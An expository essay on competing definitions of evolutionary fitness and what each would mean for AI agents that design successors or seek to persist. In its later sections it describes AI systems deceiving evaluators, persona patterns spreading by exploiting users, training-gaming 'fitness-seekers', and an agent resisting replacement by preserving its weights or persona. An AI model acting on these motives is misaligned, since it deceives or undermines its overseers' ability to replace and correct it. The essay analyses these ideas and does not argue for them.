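Pence and Ramsey's own formula has no final date. They consider every way in which an organism's line of descendants could develop. One such history is ω, the set of all of them is Ω, and Pr(ω) is the probability of a history. If *N*(ω, *t*) is the number of the organism's descendants alive at time *t* in that history, the organism's fitness is

*F* = exp( lim (1/*t*) ∫ Pr(ω) ln *N*(ω, *t*) dω ),

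where the integral runs over all of Ω and the limit is the value that the expression approaches as *t* grows without end.

If a line doubles every year, *N* is 2ᵗ and its logarithm, ln *N*, is *t* × ln 2. The integral averages ln *N* over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing by *t* gives the average growth of ln *N* per year, and exp, the inverse of the logarithm, converts this into a yearly growth factor, which is 2 here. *F* is therefore a kind of geometric mean growth for one organism's line of descendants.

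The formula comes from the mathematics of populations in varying environments, where researchers have used the same quantity to study striped bass in the Potomac River. The formula is approximately the expected number of offspring if later generations have no special effects and the variance and skew are negligible.

Pence and Ramsey designed *F* to avoid three kinds of counterexample. The first involves delayed effects. A fly with the grandchildless mutation has no descendants after two generations, so its *F* is zero however many offspring it has. The second involves timing. The organism that reproduces at age five has an *F* of about 1.15 per year, compared with 1.07 for the one that waits until ten. The third involves variance. They compare an organism that always leaves one offspring, which has an *F* of one, with an organism that leaves none or two with equal chance. The second organism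 also averages one offspring, but its *F* is zero because its line will almost surely die out.

That ranking is reasonable, but the formula would give the second organism zero even if its prospects were excellent. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of extinction makes the average logarithm minus infinity and *F* zero. If an organism leaves ten offspring with probability 0.999 and none otherwise, and its descendants independently do the same, its line has about a 99.9 percent chance of lasting forever while growing roughly tenfold each generation. Yet its *F* is lower than that of the organism that always leaves one. In a large population, geometric mean growth has this defect only when a disaster can strike every member at once. Here one death is enough, because the line starts with a single organism.

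Pence and Ramsey exclude the problem by assumption. They admit this is biologically unrealistic and suggest, among other remedies, treating a population as extinct once it falls below some small number. An agent could apply this idea by counting every dead line as if it still had one member. The organism with ten offspring then gets an *F* of just under ten, as it should. But a dead line now has a growth factor of one, the same as a line whose size never changes, so the agent would be indifferent between them.

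### Fast growth with a small risk of total loss

An agent can choose between two policies. The risky policy increases the number of its copies by 10 percent each period, but has a 1 percent chance each period of a disaster that destroys them all. The safe policy increases the number by 5 percent each period with no risk. The expected growth factor per period is 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 for the risky policy and 1.05 for the safe one. The table shows the results per initial copy.

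| Periods | Chance that the risky line survives | Its size if it survives | Its expected size | Size of the safe line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 69 | 49.98% | 718 | 359 | 29 |
| 200 | 13.4% | 190 million | 25 million | 17,300 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 39 billion |

The risky line has the higher expected size at every date, so an agent that maximizes expected descendants should choose it whatever the horizon. The risky line is larger than the safe line for as long as it survives, so its chance of being ahead equals its chance of surviving, which falls below one half after 69 periods. An agent that wants the best chance of being ahead should therefore choose the risky policy for horizons of 68 periods or fewer, and the safe policy for horizons of 69 or more.

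With an infinite horizon, *F* is zero for the risky policy and 1.05 for the safe one. The safe policy would still rank higher if the risk were one in a million per period, even though the risky line would then have an even chance of lasting nearly 700,000 periods. If the agent compared growth only in futures where its line survives, the figures would be 1.10 for the risky policy and 1.05 for the safe one, and it would choose the risky policy no matter how likely the disaster was.

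The agent might also take the risk for ten periods and then play safe forever. Its line would then have a 90.4 percent chance of surviving permanently and, if it survived, would have 59 percent more copies than the safe line at every later date. The plan's *F* is zero because of the chance of extinction. Even if the agent were certain to survive the first ten periods, *F* would be 1.05, the same as for the safe policy, because a single gain of 59 percent does not change growth averaged over infinite time. An agent that maximized *F* would therefore give up nothing for such a gain.

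### Ceilings and lasting change

For the same reason, *F* is the same for all populations that have stopped growing, whatever their size. A line that stays at ten members forever has a growth factor of one, and so does a line that stays at ten billion. This is a common case, because food and space limit most real populations. An agent that maximized *F* would be indifferent between a permanent population of a thousand copies and one of a million.

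Pence and Ramsey acknowledge that their formula applies only where crowding has no effect on selection. For other cases they refer to adaptive dynamics, a branch of mathematical biology that measures how fast a rare new type multiplies among established residents. This can show which type will replace another under a given population ceiling, but not how much an agent should give up to raise that ceiling.

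The formula also requires the random process behind the environment to stay the same over time. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, illustrate this with a game based on peppered moths, whose color hides them on either light or dark bark. A red coin nearly always lands heads and a blue one nearly always lands tails. A player betting on heads represents a moth of one color, and the coin in use represents the forest. If a die roll before each round decides which coin to toss, the player's average score approaches one half. The same is true if the coin changes only when the die shows a six, because both coins still get used again and again. But if a single roll decides the coin for the whole game, the average approaches a number near one or near zero. A factory that permanently darkens a forest has the same effect, and an average over light and dark forests then does not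 match any moth's prospects.

An agent could account for the probability of such a change and still rank its options. But the ranking would depend on the current state of the world and on which changes are still possible, so no single number would describe how fit a design is in general.

A longer horizon creates another problem. If factories open and close over the centuries, both kinds of forest keep returning and a long-run average exists. But over that time, through mutation, both dark and light moths end up with descendants of the other color. The growth rates of the two lines eventually converge, so the measure no longer distinguishes the moths that founded them. Doulcier and colleagues conclude that no general value of fitness can both explain and predict, and they recommend methods such as adaptive dynamics instead. An AI agent's original design would probably stop mattering even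 sooner if its successors could redesign themselves completely in one step.

In *Fitness: static or dynamic?* (2021), Takacs and Bourrat, two of the same philosophers, add that a measure over infinite time is unlikely to match the differences that drive selection over the next one to a hundred generations. In Gouldian finches, for example, aggressive red-headed birds do well among black-headed ones but become worse parents when red heads are common. Population biologists describe the birds' fitness as changing with the population, while *F* is fixed.

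Abrams tried to reconcile fixed and changing values. In his account, as Takacs and Bourrat present it, a type of organism has one fixed fitness given rich food and another given poor food, so it doesn't become fitter when it finds rich food. They reply with an example in which type A averages ten offspring where nutrients are rich and six where they are poor, while type B averages the reverse. Each type lives equally often in both conditions. A biologist who separates the conditions finds selection for A where nutrients are rich and for B where they are poor. A biologist who treats them as one varied environment finds that both types average eight offspring and sees no selection. Takacs and Bourrat think whether selection occurs can't depend on how a researcher divides up the environment.

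The agent's best choice depends on whether it can recognize the conditions before it acts. If it can, it should behave like A where nutrients are plentiful and like B where they are scarce, and it will average ten offspring. If it has to commit beforehand, either type averages eight. Abrams's conditional values are useful for this kind of planning, but not for deciding how many generations to count.

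### AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris of University College London models what happens when each generation of AI systems designs the next. Harris starts from Fisher's theorem that, without mutation, the average fitness of a biological population rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its average. If half the animals in a population leave two young and half leave one, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average rises to about 1.67 in the next generation.

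Mutation can prevent this rise, and it can also make a lower peak of fitness more successful than a higher one. Harris pictures fitness as a hill above a space of possible genomes. If the hill is narrow, mutation carries most offspring off the top. The long-run growth factor of a population on the hill is

λ = *f* × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(*d*/2),

where *f* is the height of the hill, *d* is the number of dimensions in which genomes vary, and ν is the square of the ratio between the typical size of a mutation and the width of the hill. In two dimensions, a hill of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 0.76, so the population shrinks. A hill of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide as a typical mutation gives 1.36. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it.

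He doesn't use this formula for AI systems, because it assumes random changes that later mutations can reverse, while an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it. Instead he represents possible programs as an infinite tree. Each program branches into the successors it might design, with a probability for each, and no line returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. People therefore control fitness but not which successors the programs design. To find the next generation, the model multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness and divides the result among its successors according to their probabilities.

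Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest tree, every program has only one possible successor, and the fitness values along the chain can be any numbers, including ones that fall to zero. A program with lower fitness can also have more descendants later. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation A's line is three times as large as B's, but from the third generation on B's line is larger.

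Harris measures this long-run success with what he calls the lineage exponent. If one unit of program *n* has *Z*(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is

*g* = lim *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

as *s* grows without end. It is 1 for program A and 2 for program B. To calculate it, one can take the average fitness within the line in each generation and then find the geometric mean of those averages over time.

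Harris adds up all the branches of a line before he calculates its growth, so a failed branch reduces the total without making it zero. If every working program in a line has fitness 1.10, and 99 percent of its successors work equally well while the rest never reproduce, the exponent is 1.089, and the line outgrows a safe line that increases by 5 percent. This is the right result for a large line whose members fail independently. The model doesn't include shared disasters, so the exponent would mislead an agent that faced a 1 percent chance of losing its whole line at once.

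A program's exponent is at least as high as any descendant's, since the descendant's line is part of its own. If every line has an exponent, any line with a lower exponent than the first program's has a share of the population that goes to zero. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the size of the steps halves each generation. The first program has fitness 1, and the best line approaches 2 without reaching it. A line that takes even one downward step can only approach a lower value, so its exponent is below the first program's, which is 2. Its share therefore goes to zero, even if its numbers keep growing.

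### Lines that the exponent can't rank

Some lines have no exponent. Harris describes a single chain of programs that alternates between blocks of fitness 1 and fitness 2, with each block much longer than all the earlier ones combined. If the first four blocks last 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 generations, the geometric mean growth factor since the start is 1 after the first block, 1.74 after the second, 1.04 after the third and 1.99 after the fourth. It swings between 1 and 2 forever.

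If this line competes with one that grows steadily by a factor of 1.5, it makes up nearly the whole population at some dates and almost none of it at others. Harris describes such a line by the upper and lower limits of its swing, 2 and 1. An agent that judged the line by its upper limit would prefer it to the steady one, while an agent that used the lower limit would prefer the steady one. The agent still has to choose a date to find out which line will be larger when it matters.

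Two lines can also have the same exponent but end up at very different sizes. In Harris's example, one line has a constant fitness of 1, while the other has fitness *t*/(*t* + 1) in generation *t*, which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Multiplying these together, the second line is 1/2 of its original size after one generation, 1/3 after two and a thousandth after 999, while the first is unchanged. The second line's exponent is still 1, because its losses per generation become ever smaller, but its share of the population goes to zero. An agent that maximized the exponent would have no preference between the two lines.

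### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if reachable fitness has a finite upper limit and the programs meet a condition he calls η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further locked copies.

Suppose the upper limit is 2 and η is 10 percent. Once a locked program with fitness above 1.9 exists, its line multiplies by more than 1.9 in every generation. The rest of the population can't grow that fast. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less each add at most 1.9 units to the rest, and unlocked programs with higher fitness each add at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because they lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group. The locked programs above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same argument works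 for any threshold between 1.8 and 2. Eventually nearly the whole population is locked copies, which design nothing new.

A weaker condition is that every program has at least probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This guarantees only that the geometric mean of average fitness will not stay below η times the maximum in the long run, which is 0.2 in this example. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of useless programs can reappear even with locking. A new program may be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its successors make up almost the entire next generation, and most of them may be failures.

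High fitness in the model is not necessarily good for people. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving their human evaluators. If the two parts evolve independently, locking with bounded fitness drives both to their maximum. He suggests that allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment might reduce selection for deception, although programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

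Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or combine their code, and they can't adjust their designs to what other programs or people are doing. Each program's fitness is fixed, regardless of its rivals. Harris also treats the choice of successors as a mechanical property of each program, so no agent in the model compares possible successors and picks the one with the highest exponent. Such an agent would have to predict the fitness of designs that don't exist yet, over an unlimited number of generations.

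## What counts as a copy

Harris's model counts all of a program's descendants, even those whose designs have almost nothing in common with it. A program that wanted more programs like itself would leave those out. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about a related problem, the units of selection, which is whether to count the success of genes, organisms, groups or something else. An agent that aims at fitness must first decide whose success counts as its own.

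### Genes, organisms and groups

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with a herd of deer in which the swifter animals escape more predators and leave more young. The deer don't make copies of themselves, because each fawn gets half its genes from each parent, in a new combination. Short stretches of DNA last much longer, passing through many bodies almost unchanged. The biologist Richard Dawkins therefore called DNA a replicator, meaning something that exists in successive copies. He called the deer a vehicle, which houses replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. The philosopher David Hull preferred to call the deer an interactor, because it interacts as a whole with its environment and its success or failure affects which replicators spread.

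Some replicators, such as the DNA in a chicken's wing, die with the organism, while the DNA in its egg may have descendants indefinitely. Replicators also differ in how faithfully organisms pass them on. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates inheritance as very faithful for genes, moderately faithful for chromosomes and poor for whole genotypes, which sexual reproduction breaks up in every generation. But if two genes are nearly always inherited together, it makes little sense to treat them as separate replicators. An organism that reproduces asexually passes on its whole genotype.

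Critics of the gene-centered view object that a gene interacts with its environment only through a body. One copy of the sickle cell gene gives some protection against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease. The gene's success therefore depends on how many carriers have two copies and on how common malaria is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) adds that the gene's-eye view doesn't settle the level at which selection acts, because biologists can describe selection among cells, organisms or groups as a change in the numbers of genes.

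Selection among groups can favor behavior that selection within each group opposes. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Each animal leaves one offspring plus 0.02 for every helper in its group, and helping reduces the helper's own total by 0.2. In the first group, helpers leave 2.4 offspring each and the others 2.6, so the helpers' share falls from 80 to 79 percent. In the second group, it falls from 20 to 18 percent. But the first group grows so much faster that helpers go from 50 to 57 percent of all the animals.

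The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming and keep differing from each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every model of group selection before 1978 assumed that migrants from all groups mixed in one pool before founding new groups. Mixing removes most of the differences unless the new groups are very small. If the founders of each new group all come from the same old group, the differences persist and group selection works under a much wider range of conditions. An AI company does something similar when it copies a successful team of agents as a team. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson expects a team that reproduces this way to value both its own reproduction and that of its parts. This leaves open what a member should do when it could gain copies at the team's expense.

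Elisabeth Lloyd's encyclopedia entry separates the question of which things interact with the environment from that of who ultimately benefits from selection. Dawkins's answer to the second question is surviving genes, because he thinks a beneficiary must also start the causal chain that leads to the benefit. One could instead say that species or lineages benefit, but Lloyd found nobody who held that view. An agent that chooses what to maximize also chooses a beneficiary, though biologists can leave open who benefits.

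### Hamilton's rule

Helping can also spread without separate groups if helpers direct it to relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene for helping. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when this happens. A gene for helping spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, *c* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

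Suppose two full sisters can each raise four young. If one spends part of the season helping the other, the helper raises three and her sister raises seven. The benefit is three and the cost is one. Since *r* is 1/2, *r* × *b* is 1.5, which is more than the cost, so the gene for helping spreads. If they were half-sisters, *r* would be 1/4 and *r* × *b* only 0.75, so the gene wouldn't spread.

Hamilton's measure, inclusive fitness, starts with the young that an animal raises without anyone's help and adds its effect on the number of young its relatives raise, weighted by relatedness. Suppose an animal raises three young instead of four because she helps her full sister, who then raises seven instead of four. The helper's inclusive fitness is 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, compared with 4 if she doesn't help. The four young that her sister would have had anyway don't count, because the helper did nothing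 to produce them. If they did count, an animal's fitness would rise whenever a cousin it had never met raised more young.

Clones have a relatedness of 1, so helping another clone raises the helper's inclusive fitness whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. An AI agent that maximized its fitness and counted each copy of its weights as a copy of itself would give up one copy to save two others.

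### Dawkins's five senses of fitness

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins distinguished five senses in which biologists had used "fitness", partly because writers so easily switched between them. The table applies the five senses to the two sisters.

| Sense | What has the fitness | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, as in Darwin's day | An organism or type | How well equipped it is to survive and reproduce | No number |
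| Population genetics | A genotype | The average offspring of its bearers, relative to another genotype | 4.25 against 4, or about 1.06 |
| Classical | An organism | Its own young that reach adulthood | 3 if she helps, 4 if not |
| Inclusive | An organism | Young raised unaided, plus weighted effects on relatives | 4.5 if she helps, 4 if not |
| Personal | An organism | Its own young, including those it owes to relatives' help | 3 for the helper, 7 for her sister |

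The figure of 4.25 assumes that the gene is rare and that either sister is equally likely to be the one who can help. Half the carriers can help, and they have three young each. The other half are potential recipients, who have seven young if their sister also carries the gene and four if she doesn't. These last two cases are equally likely, so carriers average 4.25 young overall.

Under Hamilton's simplifying assumptions, biologists predict the same spread of helping whether they use inclusive fitness or the average personal fitness of carriers. As goals for one animal, however, the two measures conflict. An animal that maximized inclusive fitness would help her sister, while one that maximized personal fitness would refuse and try to get her sister to help her. The second animal would also help if she averaged personal fitness over all the situations a carrier of her gene might be in, but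 she would then be counting the gene's success instead of her own.

All the numerical measures depend on identifying offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, this is difficult for clones, colonies and communities of several species, such as termites and the fungus they live with. Counting genes doesn't capture how such a colony changes either, because some of its adaptations include nonliving material. Some philosophers argue that some individuals adapt without reproducing.

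### A firm that changes hands

A firm is more like the termite colony than the deer, because it combines people, buildings, contracts and money, and any of these can leave while the rest continue. Someone who wants to measure its fitness could follow the legal entity, the owners' capital, the brand or the routines. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter chose routines, which are a firm's regular ways of doing things, such as making its products, hiring staff and deciding how much to invest. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they gave routines the role that genes play in biology. A profitable firm can expand and use its routines on a larger scale, and competitors may imitate them. Whether firms copy routines faithfully enough to evolve is a separate question.

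Suppose a family owns a baking company worth $50 million. A competitor offers $65 million in cash and plans to dissolve the company, close the bakeries and sell its own bread under the family's brand in three times as many shops. A second buyer offers $45 million. It would also dissolve the company, and it would drop the brand, but it wants to teach the family's baking methods in twenty of its own plants.

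If the manager counts the owners' capital, the company should accept the first offer, which leaves the family 30 percent richer and is also best for the brand. If the manager counts routines, the second offer is better, even though the owners lose money and the name disappears. If the manager counts only the legal entity, the company should refuse both.

The family would probably take the $65 million, because the owners decide whether to sell. But their control of the company doesn't make their capital the right unit for a theory of how firms evolve. Nelson and Winter would look at which baking methods were in use ten years later, even if the family had by then put its money into apartment buildings.

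### The color purple

The first buyer's plan makes the brand much more common, but the brand may depend on the bread it has just replaced. Hanson illustrates this problem in *On Evolved Values* with the color purple. People who spread the use of purple may think they are winning the evolutionary game. But if more purple doesn't help the other things that led them to promote it, and those things reproduce less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline too.

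Suppose a thousand enthusiasts each paint ten houses purple every year, a coat of paint lasts ten years, and the number of enthusiasts falls by ten percent a year. After ten years there are about 65,000 purple houses but only about 350 enthusiasts. From then on, the number of purple houses also falls by ten percent a year. Someone who counted only houses would think for the first decade that purple was succeeding.

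Purple might keep spreading after the last enthusiast had gone, for example if passers-by imitated the purple houses they saw. Hanson's point would still hold for the enthusiasts, who would have helped a color spread while making everything else about themselves less likely to last. He also applies it to altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge, and reproduces less in the long term as a result, makes it less likely that future people will build such bridges.

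Hanson accepts that people should drop parts of the package that hurt the rest, such as genetic diseases and destructive cultural habits. But an agent that can redesign itself may keep finding parts to drop. Suppose that in each generation it replaces a random tenth of its design with something that reproduces better. Each replacement helps the remaining nine tenths reproduce. But after 20 generations about 12 percent of the original design is left, and after 44, less than one percent. The agent has to decide how much of the package must survive for the result to count as its own success.

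### Instances, weights and personas

*The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that individuality in AI systems is often more like that of plants than that of people. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks growing from one root system. When a climber reaches the summit of Everest, their body, mind and motivation all get there together, but in an AI system these can separate.

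The individual might be a running instance, the system in one conversation. What an instance picks up during the conversation usually isn't passed on, like a mutation in a chicken's wing, unless someone saves it in a memory file or trains a later model on it. The individual might instead be the weights, which computers can copy exactly and run in thousands of conversations at once. Kulveit also considers the model family, which a developer keeps updating while preserving its name and general character.

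What an agent counts as a copy affects which other systems it has reason to compete with. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence, with a point for every hit. A real fight is hard to produce because the same brain controls both hands and knows how each will move. Suppose two instances of the same model bid for the same contract on behalf of different customers. They are rivals if each counts only itself, but if both count copies of their weights, neither has reason to prefer one winner over the other, unless the result affects how many copies will run later.

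Personas can be separated entirely from weights. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a user of an AI assistant is in an important sense talking to a character that the underlying system simulates. The same weights can support many characters. Kulveit thinks a developer with enough examples of a character could probably reproduce it fairly well by fine-tuning a different model (giving it further training).

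Users have already moved personas between companies' models. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes characters that nearly always began in some form of ChatGPT. Users then carried them to other models, often apparently at the AI's suggestion, and spread "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out similar characters. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that these characters claim to be sentient and are preoccupied with a quasi-religious idea called "the Spiral", and it lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the models that can behave this way.

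A prompt moves text between models, but not weights. eggsyntax's *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents whose identity consists of a few text files and which use a language model to think. Such an agent can spread much more easily than a frontier model because it doesn't have to take the model along. But it depends on access to someone else's model, as a virus depends on its host's cells.

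Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that if personas spread like this, the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in both people and models, and the persona is more like a symptom. What the persona wants may therefore have little to do with what makes the pattern spread. A persona that sincerely wants peaceful coexistence could belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting its users. A persona that seems distressed, or really is, might spread well because people respond to distress.

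Douglas also expects different routes of transmission to favor different patterns. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship does better if the user stays well enough to keep coming back, while one that spreads through text in a future model's training data only requires the user to post the text. This is an analogy with biological parasites. As a test, Douglas proposes that if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, with the same style and kinds of users, that would be evidence against strong selection.

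### An upgrade that replaces the weights

Suppose a developer trains a new model from scratch, gives it the old assistant's name and manner, and moves all the customers to it overnight. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the agent counts | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| This running instance | Running | Ended |
| The old weights | 10,000 copies in use | One copy in an archive |
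| The persona | 10,000 instances | 30,000 instances |
| The developer's whole model line | 15,000 instances | 35,000 instances |

An agent that could spend its last day before being replaced on one project would choose differently depending on what it counts as a copy of itself. If it counts its running instance, it should try to prolong the conversation. If it counts the weights, it should persuade customers who rely on the old model to ask the developer to keep it in service. If it counts the persona, it should supply examples of its conversations for training the new model. If it counts the developer's model line, it should help find faults in the new model, even if the developer then gives that model a different persona. An agent that counts the persona would also choose differently from one that counts the model line if a competitor offered to host the persona, because the persona would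 gain users while the developer lost them.

"The number of copies" needs a further definition, because whether an archived copy counts depends on what the agent wants. One well-protected file may satisfy an agent that wants its weights to exist somewhere, but it does nothing for an agent that wants them to be in use until someone runs the file again.

Kulveit asked ChatGPT 4.5 to write stories about AI identity, with minimal guidance. In one of them, an AI character tells a user that there is no need to steal its weights, because the user can save their conversations and fine-tune a freely available model on them. The character compares this to reincarnation. It treats a model with its persona as a copy of itself, even though the weights are different. Kulveit also describes how Claude Opus answered when asked what it might do if a model trained to promote militaristic nationalism were about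 to replace it. Its suggestions included protecting its values in successor systems, even if the particular instance was replaced, and working with other AI systems that shared its ethics. If a copy is any system that shares its values, another company's model could count as one. Both texts are answers to prompts, so they show that models can reason about themselves in these terms, and Kulveit claims little more than that for the stories.

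### A successful successor unlike its parent

A developer can also make a successor by distillation, training a new model to imitate the outputs of an old one. The new model may have a different structure and none of the old weights. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a comparable process in nature counts as reproduction. James Griesemer thinks that reproduction requires material to pass from parent to offspring. On a strict version of his view, even an exact copy of the weights on another machine would not be offspring, since only information reaches it. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires only that we can tell "who came from whom, and roughly where one begins and another ends". Griesemer finds material overlap between generations of retroviruses, but Godfrey-Smith does not. Bence Nanay requires only that a property be copied, so a distilled model could reproduce its parent's style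 of argument without reproducing its skill at arithmetic.

Even if the agent accepts every successor as offspring, it may not want to weight them all equally. Harris's lineage exponent counts descent and ignores resemblance. By contrast, *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015) proposes a measure for humans that extends inclusive fitness to include producing organisms that are merely similar in their observable traits. A teacher whose students come to act like her would gain fitness by this measure even if none of them were related to her.

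Suppose an agent can fund one of two successors. The faithful one would behave as the agent does in 99 percent of situations and would run in 1,000 copies. The radical one would do so in 90 percent of situations and would run in a million copies. If the agent simply counts copies, the radical successor scores a million and the faithful one scores 1,000. If it weights each copy by how often it behaves as the agent does, the radical successor still scores higher, with 900,000 to the faithful one's 990.

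But Hamilton's relatedness measures how much more alike two relatives are than two random members of the population. Human siblings have a relatedness of one half even though any two people share nearly all their DNA. Suppose the average competitor's model also matches the agent in 90 percent of situations, since companies train their models on similar text. A successor with a resemblance of *s* then has a relatedness of

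(*s* − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90).

The faithful successor's relatedness is 0.9, so its thousand copies count as 900. The radical successor's relatedness is zero, so its million copies count for no more than a competitor's would. If the radical successor matched the agent in only 85 percent of situations, its relatedness would be −0.5, and the agent would have a reason to prevent it from spreading.

The agent might reply that it cares about only one trait, its aim of maximizing fitness, and that the radical successor inherits that trait completely. Then the million copies count in full. But if sharing that trait is enough, an unrelated company's fitness maximizer also counts as a copy, and the agent has no reason to compete with it. To exclude that system, the agent has to require descent as well as resemblance, or at least require, as van Hateren does, that it helped to produce whatever resembles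 it.

### Models that seek to be selected in training

AI safety researchers have applied the word "fitness" to a model's motivations. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening the tendencies that produced high-scoring actions. A motivation is fit if it will influence how the model behaves in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that would pursue this influence, or something that leads almost directly to it, for its own sake. It distinguishes them from schemers, which seek influence to achieve some further goal. The essay presents its types as idealized, with blurry boundaries, and says it is far from certain that training will produce any of them.

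A return-on-the-action seeker cares about the score that training assigns to its current action. This score, the return, adds up the present and future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount factor, usually one or slightly less. A reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about the reward for the whole episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. An influence-seeker cares about affecting what the model does in deployment and will give up reward to do so.

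Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a model has three options. It can take a shortcut that earns five points immediately, do careful work that earns six points two steps later, or say that the task is faulty, which earns no points but makes the developers more likely to deploy the model. The shortcut has a return of 5 and the careful work has a return of 0.9² × 6 = 4.86, so the return seeker takes the shortcut. If the reward for the episode is the plain sum of points, the episode seeker does the careful work. The influence seeker says that the task is faulty, if deployment would preserve its influence.

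The first two types would often behave identically. If training gives a single, undiscounted reward at the end of each episode, every action's return equals the reward for the episode. Such training therefore fits either motivation, much as the evolutionary record fits several definitions of fitness.

Redwood Research uses the term "terminal allies" for actions that unconditionally work toward the same thing. In a return seeker, an action's only ally is itself, and it helps a later action only if doing so raises its own return. In an episode seeker, all the actions that share a reward are allies, even across conversations, because conversations that contribute to one shared reward belong to the same episode. But if training rewards a model separately for checking its own work, the work and the check belong to different episodes.

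An action that earns a high return is over by the time training responds to it. Training carries forward the tendency behind the action, so the action resembles Dawkins's vehicle and the tendency resembles his replicator. A return seeker works for one vehicle, and an episode seeker for a group of them. An influence-seeker comes closest to working for the replicator, which here is a pattern of thinking inside the model. It would succeed even if retraining changed the persona and most of the weights, as long as that pattern stayed in control.

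## Resources, profit and survival

An agent that can't decide what counts as a copy of itself could try to control as much as possible or to last as long as possible, since neither goal requires it to count descendants. Biologists have proposed both as measures of fitness. Economists have studied how the two goals conflict in firms, where the policy that earns the owners the most money can make bankruptcy certain.

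### Energy as a measure of fitness

In *Energy and Evolution* (1976), the biologist Leigh Van Valen collected about ten conflicting answers to what natural selection maximizes, including the number of individuals, their total mass and their efficiency. He proposed measuring fitness by the trophic energy an organism controls, meaning the energy that green plants get from sunlight and other organisms get from food.

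Suppose two grass seedlings each spread over a field by sending out side shoots. In one field the shoots stay connected, and in the other the connections die away. A biologist who counts individuals finds one plant in the first field and thousands in the second, though Van Valen considers the biological difference trivial. Both fields capture about the same sunlight, so by his measure they are equally fit. The measure would also work for an aspen grove, whether biologists count its trunks as one individual or many.

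Measuring energy also captures success through growth. Van Valen cites a 1972 projection that the genes for blood group A would fall from 21.5 to 20.5 percent of the human total in about 35 years. The reason was that the genes were rare in most of the large populations that were growing fastest, not that people with them were having fewer children than their neighbors. Van Valen saw this as selection among groups, caused by their cultures, even though no group had died out or split into new ones.

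He chose energy over water or minerals because he thought organisms compete for other resources only to get more energy. A desert plant has far more sunlight than it can use, so it competes for water. But if extra water didn't let it use more sunlight, selection wouldn't favor getting more water. He called resources like water surrogates. Money is similar for a firm or an AI agent, since it is useful for almost any goal without having to be the goal.

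But controlling a resource helps an organism survive and reproduce only if the organism uses it. Van Valen partly accepted this. He started with the energy an organism controls and subtracted waste, the energy contained in its body, reserves it defends but doesn't use, and the energy it needs to stay alive. He called the remainder, which is available for growth and reproduction, expansive energy and equated it with fitness. He estimated that modern humans and a palm each use about two percent of their energy this way.

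An organism can still use expansive energy badly. The bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may put more energy into reproduction than its neighbors do, and all its chicks starve. A measure over a longer period can deal with this. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), defined the fitness of any biological unit as

*F* = ∫ *e*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*,

where the integral runs from now to the infinite future, *e*(*t*) is the expansive energy that the unit can expect to have at time *t*, and *w*(*t*) is the weight given to that time. The starved chicks use no energy later, so they add nothing. But if chicks do survive, a biologist can include their energy only by treating them and their mother as one unit. The question of what counts as a descendant therefore comes back as the question of whose energy to add up.

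Van Valen called the weights arbitrary and said he would choose ones that decline slowly and exponentially. The rate of decline can determine what an agent should do. Suppose one plan yields 10 units of expansive energy a year forever, and another yields nothing for a century and then 50 units a year. If the weights fall by one percent a year, the weighted totals are about 1,000 and 1,840, so the agent should choose the second plan. At three percent a year, they are about 330 and 80, so it should choose the first. Van Valen concluded that selection on different time scales rules out any definition of fitness "that is both general and precise".

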